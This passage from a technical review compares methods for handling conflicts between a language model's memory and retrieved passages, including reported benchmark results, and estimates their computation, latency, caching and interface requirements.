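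The tests used about 720 questions from PopQA and 125 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. Astute RAG is a prompting method that combines a model's memory with retrieved passages.

| Model and method | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain prompt | 48.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CAD | 40.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, KCR with text chains | 86.7 | 83.2 |
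| Qwen2.5 7B, KCR with graph chains | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.1, Astute RAG | 66.9 | 57.6 |

The gain over the plain prompt is large, but the comparison with GPT-5.1 is uneven because KCR had trained on other questions from the same two collections. KCR also beat plain fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without its extra rewards, so those rewards seem to help. But the model may have learned how the false passages in these collections are written, which would not help with a real search.

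The CAD results are doubtful. They are identical for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B on every measure, which suggests a mistake. The score of 31.2% on yes-or-no questions is also worse than guessing. KCR handles only conflicts between two sides, one of which must be right, so its training doesn't encourage abstaining.

### Giving the model signals about the conflict

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), which handles conflicts between a model's memory and a passage by intervening even earlier, before the model writes anything. TCR computes three numbers: how well the passage matches the question's topic, how factually consistent it is, and how likely the model is to know the answer. A small network turns these numbers into vectors and places them in front of the prompt, along with 20 trained vectors that act like extra words.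 TCR doesn't change the model's weights or edit the answer afterwards.

Ye and colleagues trained two encoders to distinguish shared topic from factual consistency, using Wikidata facts paired with paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences. A contradiction should score high on topic and low on consistency. When the method is applied, however, the paper's formula compares the passage with the question. A question usually does not state its answer, so it is unclear how this comparison could show that the passage contradicts the model's memory.

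TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for a prompted model. On Natural Questions with one web page per question, Llama 3 8B scored 54.8% with TCR and 51.2% with Astute RAG.

TCR's results on misleading passages contradict each other. The abstract reports that TCR reduced the rate at which these passages override the model's knowledge by 29.3 points. The results table also marks a lower rate as better, but shows it rising from 19.5 to 61.9 for Llama 3 8B. The label may be wrong, and a higher score may be better, but the size of the change still doesn't match the abstract. So these figures are not good evidence that TCR resists false passages.

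TCR's behaviour depends heavily on the model's estimate of its own knowledge. When that estimate was below 0.3, the model switched to the passage's answer about 42% of the time, compared with 4% when it was above 0.7. Like Adaptive Regime Routing, TCR would therefore keep an outdated answer as readily as a correct one when the model's estimate is high.

### Estimating how often the sources are right

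*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) reports an independent test that asked the same questions with database facts in the prompt that were right, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counted as zero. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.5 with an ordinary prompt, 17.0 with TCR, 16.3 with CAD and 15.0 with AdaCAD. The researchers had to retrain TCR and fix its published code, so the original version might have scored higher.

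The decoders lost points partly because they made the model abstain less. For 267 questions that Llama could answer from memory, the prompt contained wrong facts. Llama answered incorrectly 19.9% of the time with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with CAD, and 69.7% with AdaCAD. It answered correctly only 11% to 13% of the time with each method, so CAD and AdaCAD had mainly turned abstentions into errors.

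AdaCAD's variable strength did not help because it depends on the size of a disagreement, not on which side is right. With wrong facts in the prompt, the strength averaged 0.375 when the model's memory was right and 0.367 when it was not.

Pham Van and Tran's own system asks the model to write down what it knows as short notes, and a trained component gives each note a confidence level. The model then states separately what the supplied facts imply and what it knows. A selector estimates the probability that each of four candidate answers is right, and adjusts the candidates that come from the supplied facts:

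new odds = old odds × (odds of π / odds of π₀)

Here π is the developer's estimate of how often the supplied facts are right, and π₀ is the share of supplied facts that were right in the selector's training data, 25%. Suppose a candidate has a 40% chance of being right, or odds of 2 to 3. If the developer sets π to 75%, the odds rise ninefold to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The system answers if the best candidate's probability is above 50% and otherwise abstains.

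This raised Llama's score to 35.0. On an outside test in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system beat TCR by 25.6 points but still scored −29.1, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones. The system also can't make up for missing knowledge. On questions about housing law, which Qwen3.5 35B mostly got wrong, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

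### Would a reviser share the writer's bias?

Yang and colleagues built ContextConflict, a set of 5,781 items, to test conflicts between passages. They distinguish six types:

| Type | Why the passages differ | What the model should do | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some are false | Find the right answer | 61.5% |
| Inferential | Their reasoning leads to different conclusions | Find the right answer | 44.3% |
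| Temporal | Each was true at a different time | Find the right answer | 68.0% |
| Granularity | They give different levels of detail | Combine them | – |
| Perspective | They take opposing views | Present all the views | – |
| Ambiguity | They describe different things with the same name | Keep them apart | – |

The seven models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the best accuracies describe models from 2025.

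For the last three types, the researchers estimated each passage's contribution to an answer by measuring how much it raised the answer's probability, averaged over all combinations of the other passages. In ambiguity conflicts, the first passage contributed 69% of Llama 3.1 8B's answer, compared with the third it would contribute in an even split over about three passages. All seven models favoured earlier passages. When the researchers shuffled the order for Llama, the first passage's share was still 59%.

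Nobody has tested whether a reviser also has this bias, but it probably would if it read the same passages in the same order. Its draft may already follow the first passage, and models tend to keep an answer they have given. Using a different model as the reviser may not help, since all seven had the same bias. Checking each claim against one passage at a time would remove the effect of order from the check, but not from a final step that reads all the results together. Running the reviser twice, with the passages in opposite orders, would take less compute, and any claim whose verdict changed could be treated as unresolved.

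Yang and colleagues reduced the bias during generation by shifting the model's internal state towards the average of its states when given each passage alone. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7%, and on misinformation from 27.5% to 35.4%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it makes the model use the passages more evenly without identifying which one is reliable.

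### Facts that can change

When two sources conflict, one clue to which is right is whether the fact can change. The baseball player Juan Soto was born in Santo Domingo, so a passage that gives Havana as his birthplace must be wrong. But if a model learned in training that Soto plays for the San Diego Padres and a newer passage says the New York Mets, the passage may well be right, because players change teams.

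In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether models use this clue. They collected 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and a similar number of fixed ones, and gave the models one passage per question. In a sample of the results, another model judged how far each written chain of reasoning got. The table shows percentages for the two cases in which the clue should help.

| Step in the reasoning | Qwen3 8B: fixed fact, false passage | changed fact, true passage | GPT-OSS-120B: fixed fact, false passage | changed fact, true passage |
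|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the conflict | 16.8 | 10.2 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| Judges whether the fact can change | 16.9 | 29.4 | 79.0 | 90.9 |
| Uses that judgement | 3.1 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 62.9 |

The small model rarely detected the conflict. Wallat and colleagues conclude that larger models detect it but don't use their judgement of whether the fact can change. This conclusion fits the fixed facts best, since GPT-OSS-120B made the judgement in 79.0% of those cases and used it in 3.5%. On changed facts, it used the judgement in 62.9% of cases. Even the larger model failed to detect most conflicts, although for half of the fixed facts it had no correct memory to compare with the passage.

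Telling GPT-OSS-120B to consider whether the answer might change helped it accept updates but not reject errors. Its accuracy on changed facts rose from 63.7% to 74.5%. On fixed facts, it gave the answer from the false passage 57.5% of the time with the instruction and 57.8% without it.

These results suggest that a system that revises an answer only when the model reports a conflict would miss many conflicts. Asking for a better explanation may not help either, since a model can correctly judge that a birthplace is fixed and still accept the wrong city. It is safer to have a program compare the closed-book answer with the passage's answer and decide what to do. The program can start another search if the birthplaces differ, or choose the source with the later date if the teams differ. The date rule would still accept a recent but false passage placing Soto at the Chicago White Sox, so the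 system would need a second source before changing the answer.

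## What does each approach cost in computation, waiting time and access to the model?

A second prompt, a support check and an extra search all take computation, and some also keep the user waiting. The amount of computation and waiting depends mainly on the lengths of the passage and the answer. Suppose a prompt contains a 1,000-token passage and 50 tokens of question and instructions. The answer might be 20 tokens long, enough for a short sentence, or 800, more than a page.

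### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

The first forward pass processes the whole prompt at once and gives the distribution for the first token of the answer. Each later token needs another pass, but that pass processes only one new token because the model keeps its intermediate results, called key-value states, for the earlier tokens.

Processing one token takes far less arithmetic than processing 1,000 in a single pass, but either way the hardware has to fetch all the model's weights from memory. For a model with eight billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, that means moving 16 gigabytes for every token generated. The number of tokens processed therefore roughly tracks the amount of arithmetic but is a poor measure of waiting time.

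Let C be the length of the passage, Q the length of the question and n the length of the answer. Ordinary decoding processes C + Q + n tokens. CAD's second prompt leaves out the passage, so it adds only Q + n, and the ratio of CAD's tokens to ordinary decoding's is

1 + (Q + n) / (C + Q + n)

The ratio is 1 + 70/1,070, or about 1.07, for the 20-token answer and 1 + 850/1,850, or about 1.46, for the 800-token answer. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer also counts towards n, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the 800-token answer would raise the ratio to 1.74.

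Some methods keep a passage in the second prompt. Instructive Decoding, for example, changes only the instruction. The two prompts are then about equally long, so the ratio is about 2, whatever the length of the answer. Lee and colleagues measured average ratios of 1.18 for CAD and 2.01 for Instructive Decoding, which fit this calculation.

For short answers, token counts understate CAD's extra work. To write a 20-token answer, CAD processes only 7% more tokens than ordinary decoding, but it needs 40 forward passes instead of 20. A decoder that also runs the model on each of five passages separately needs at least six forward passes per token.

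### What a revision costs on average

A revision-based system always pays for the draft and the check, but it pays for a rewrite only when the draft fails. Measured in ordinary answers,

expected cost = 1 + check + (share revised × rewrite)

The refiner reads the passage, the question and the draft, then writes an answer about as long as the draft. For the short answer, this takes 1,090 tokens, or 1.02 times as many as an ordinary answer. If the system checks its drafts by word matching, which takes almost no computation, and rewrites 20% of them, the average total is 1 + 0.2 × 1.02, or about 1.2 times an ordinary answer. If a model rereads the passage to check every draft, each check adds about 1 and the total rises to 2.2. Most of the extra computation then goes to checking drafts that need no change.

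The table compares the methods and gives token counts relative to ordinary decoding. The revision rows assume that 20% of drafts need rewriting and that a model acting as checker writes a one-token verdict.

| Method | 20-token answer: tokens | forward passes | 800-token answer: tokens | forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1.00 | 20 | 1.00 | 800 |
| CAD | 1.07 | 40 | 1.46 | 1,600 |
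| Contrast with a prompt that keeps a passage | 2.00 | 40 | 2.00 | 1,600 |
| Revision after word matching | 1.20 | 24 | 1.29 | 960 |
| Revision after a check by a model | 2.20 | 25 | 2.29 | 961 |

For the short answer, revision with a model as checker processes about twice as many tokens as CAD but needs fewer forward passes, because the checker takes a long input and generates very little text. This also keeps the added price down if a provider charges more for output tokens than for input tokens. If output tokens were five times the price, checking the 800-token draft would double the number of tokens but add about 37% to the price of the answer.

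When word matching is used to check answers, revision processes fewer tokens than CAD if fewer than about 6% of short answers or 32% of long ones need a rewrite. The 32% figure is of limited use because word matching doesn't work for checking long answers that paraphrase their source.

Long answers usually need a check for each claim, which can take much more computation than the draft. If a system splits the 800-token answer into 16 claims of 50 tokens and compares each with the full passage, it processes 16,800 tokens, about nine times as many as for the draft. Repeated rounds add more computation. If the system rechecks every rewritten answer, half of them fail again, and it allows up to three rounds, the computation for the 20-token case rises from 2.2 to about 2.7.

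A web search uses no model tokens, but the model has to read the results. Five search results of 200 tokens each would roughly double the text in a check. Systems that correct image captions require similar extra computation. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, say these systems usually make three to five model calls per caption, one after another.

### Reusing a passage the model has already read

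Much of the computation in checking an answer goes to rereading the same passage. A service can avoid this by keeping the key-value states from the first request, which OpenAI calls prompt caching. For GPT-5.6 and later models, caching works only if the prompts share a beginning of at least 1,024 tokens. Storing that beginning costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs 0.1 or 0.05 times the normal price, depending on the model.

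At the 0.1 rate, reading a passage once for the draft and once for the check costs 1.35 times as much as a single reading, instead of twice as much. With 16 separate claims, the system reads the passage 17 times for the price of 2.85 readings.

These savings depend on the layout of the prompt. Each token's states depend on everything before it, so if the first line changes, all the stored states after it have to be recomputed. The prompts for the draft and the check therefore need to begin with the same text, including the passage, and put the instructions for each task after it.

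Even then, OpenAI's default caching may not help, because it marks the end of the latest eligible message as the end of the reusable text. Messages that contain the same passage but end with different questions do not match at that point. In a July 2026 forum post, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a developer describes what looks like this problem. When prompts shared about 3,887 tokens but had different endings, the service reused nothing and stored the text again each time. Developers can instead place their own marker directly after the passage.

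Caching saves little computation in CAD because the second prompt has no passage and is already short. It could help Instructive Decoding, but Lee and colleagues put the instruction before the passage, so the two prompts differ from the start. If the instruction came after the passage, both prompts could share the passage's cached states, and the number of tokens processed would fall close to CAD's. This order might also change the answers, so it would need to be tested separately.

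A program can also load a passage into OpenAI's cache before the user asks anything, for instance when someone opens a contract. This shortens the wait for the first token but does not speed up the rest of the answer. A later request reuses the cached states only if it reaches a machine that still holds them.

### How long the user waits

Many services stream their answers, showing each token as soon as the model generates it. CAD works with streaming because each token is final once it is chosen. The two forward passes for a token don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time, on two processors or on one with spare capacity. This removes most of the added delay but not the extra computation.

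A revision-based system must finish the draft before checking it, and finish the check before rewriting the draft. The next table gives approximate waiting times for the 800-token answer, assuming that the model takes 0.2 seconds to read each prompt and 0.03 seconds to write each token.

| Method | First visible text | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.2 s | 24 s |
| CAD, passes side by side | 0.2 s | 24 s |
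| CAD, passes one after another | 0.4 s | 48 s |
| Revision, draft passes the check | 24.4 s | 24 s |
| Revision, draft fails and the system streams the rewrite | 24.6 s | 49 s |

So revision adds little to the total time when the draft is sound, but the user looks at an empty screen for 24 seconds. Under the same assumptions, the user waits about one second for a 20-token answer if the draft is sound and less than two if it is rewritten, which few users would mind.

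The system could show the draft immediately and correct it later, but a user might copy or act on a claim before it changes. Checking each sentence while the model writes the next one would shorten the wait, but could miss a contradiction with a later sentence. Standard software may not support changes to streamed text. For example, LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many model providers, has safety filters that can block a streamed response but can rewrite only responses that are not streamed.

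Rewriting can take less time than drafting. A system that deletes unsupported claims doesn't need to generate new text, and a refiner that returns only the changed sentences writes far fewer tokens. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes another shortcut, called Predicted Outputs. A program sends the expected text, such as the draft, and the service responds much faster where the new answer matches it. The feature is meant for files that need only minor changes, and a careful refiner also makes only minor changes to a draft. Support for such settings varies by model.

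Searches also add delay. CounterRefine's three follow-up searches can run at the same time because they depend only on the question and the draft, but a second round of revision has to wait for the first.

### Measured times

Published timings broadly agree with this arithmetic, but they come from different tasks and machines. Lee and colleagues timed Qwen3-8B on an A100 data-centre processor, running one question at a time. On 300 questions with ordinary passages, CAD took 1.32 times as long as ordinary sampling, and Accept-or-Repair (AoR) took 1.30 times as long. The answers were only a few words long, so reading the passage probably took up much of the time, which would explain why CAD took well under twice as long as ordinary sampling.

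AoR was about as fast as CAD because it returned most answers after the first attempt. It also saved time by generating the closed-book answer at the same time as the CAD repair. In the main experiment, about 16% of answers to such questions failed the check. If the share was the same in the timing test, a question that needed repair took nearly three times as long as ordinary sampling. On NQ-Swap, where 30% of answers fail, the average time would then be about 1.5 times that of ordinary sampling, instead of 1.3 times.

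Khandelwal and colleagues timed three decoders with Llama 3 8B on V100 processors, using 500 questions from NQ-Swap. They ran the two passes in parallel on two processors and do not give a batch size. Average latency was 1.23 seconds for CAD, 1.24 for AdaCAD and 1.63 for CoCoA. They describe these figures as seconds per token in the text, but only as "average latency" in the table. The figures are probably for whole answers, because more than a second per token would be extremely slow for a model of this size.

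CoCoA took about a third longer than CAD, although both need two forward passes per token. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the three signals that CoCoA computes. AdaCAD's single signal added only 0.01 seconds, so more efficient code might remove much of CoCoA's delay. The test did not include ordinary decoding, so it cannot show how much time the second pass adds.

Wu and colleagues made that comparison for a vision task, measuring how long LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images, took to generate each token on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. Ordinary decoding took about 30 milliseconds, and two methods that run the model twice per token each took about 56. One of them, VCD, contrasts the image with a noisy copy, much as CAD contrasts prompts with and without a passage. These times cover only token generation, which is why they nearly double while CAD's total time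 for short text answers rose by only a third.

Wu and colleagues' own method, which adds prepared vectors to the model's internal state in a single pass, took 28 milliseconds. That is no slower than ordinary decoding, given the variation between measurements. A method that searches several continuations and sometimes backtracks took 464 milliseconds on average. Correction during decoding can therefore add almost no delay or a long one, depending on how often it runs the model.

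### What the interfaces allow

Prompted revision needs only text in and text out, so it works with any commercial model. The drafter, the checker and the refiner can even come from different companies. Decoding-time methods need much more access:

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Prompted revision | Text output |
| Support score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | Log probabilities for one token |
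| CAD and its variants | Full distributions for both prompts, and control over every token |
| Editing the internal state | Access to the model's layers while it runs |
| Training the model | The weights, or a service that trains them |

OpenAI's chat interface can return log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. That is normally enough for a yes-or-no check, but the list tends to omit the values CAD needs. On the Ireland question, 1971 might not be among the 20 most likely tokens when the model doesn't see the passage. CAD divides by the token's probability in that case, so with α = 1, its score for 1971 is 100 times higher if the missing probability is 0.001% than if it is 0.1%.

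The interface also lets a program raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, but it applies the same adjustment throughout a response, while CAD's adjustment changes at every step. A program could instead request one token at a time under each prompt, if the service lets it supply the beginning of the answer. For an 800-token answer, this would take 1,600 requests and, without caching, about 1.5 million tokens.

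Some of OpenAI's strongest models do not return log probabilities. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning switched off. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through OpenAI's software library, mainly for testing. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the settings for log probabilities and adjusting logits as "ignored". Most unsupported settings produce no error, so a program that asks for probabilities may receive an answer without them. Developers who port a decoder or a support score to this interface should check for missing values.

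Developers who run an open model on their own hardware can read the full distributions and choose each token. Lee and colleagues did this with the public libraries PyTorch and Transformers. Software that serves many users at once may need changes, because CAD has to process two prompts together and append the same token to both.

CAD has a problem with reasoning models that access alone does not solve. It adds the text generated so far to both prompts, the one with the passage and the one without. If the model's reasoning quotes the passage, the quotation enters the second prompt too, which weakens the contrast between them. Lee and colleagues ran their Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, so their results do not show how serious this problem is.

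### Spreading the cost of training

Training a model to handle conflicts costs a lot at the start and can cost nothing extra for each answer afterwards. If T is the cost of training, measured in ordinary answers, and N is the number of questions the model will answer, the average cost per question is

1 + T / N

Suppose training uses as much computation as a million ordinary answers. A revision-based system uses 2.2 times the computation of an ordinary answer for each short answer, so the trained model saves 1.2 each time and makes up for its training after about 830,000 questions. Compared with revision after word matching, which uses 1.2, this takes five million questions. Compared with CAD, at 1.07, it takes about 15 million, though 1.07 understates CAD's computation because CAD doubles the number of forward passes.

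At 10,000 questions a day, 830,000 questions take about 12 weeks. If the developer switches to a new base model before then, the training will have used more computation than it saved, and the new model will need training too. Prompts and decoding formulas are easier to carry over, but they also need new tests and often new settings.

The calculation applies to a trained model that answers once and needs no further check, such as one trained with Self-Distillation Zero. A model trained with SCoRe still writes two attempts for every question, so it takes about as much computation to run as a system that always revises.

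Preparing the training data can take a lot of computation. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues generated about 270,000 answers, counting both drafts and revisions, to train their revision policy. Spread over a million later questions, that adds about 0.27 answers per question, not counting the training itself. Wu and colleagues' vectors take only minutes to compute from about a hundred examples, but a developer has to find suitable settings for each model, because the same adjustment reduced errors in some models and increased them in others.
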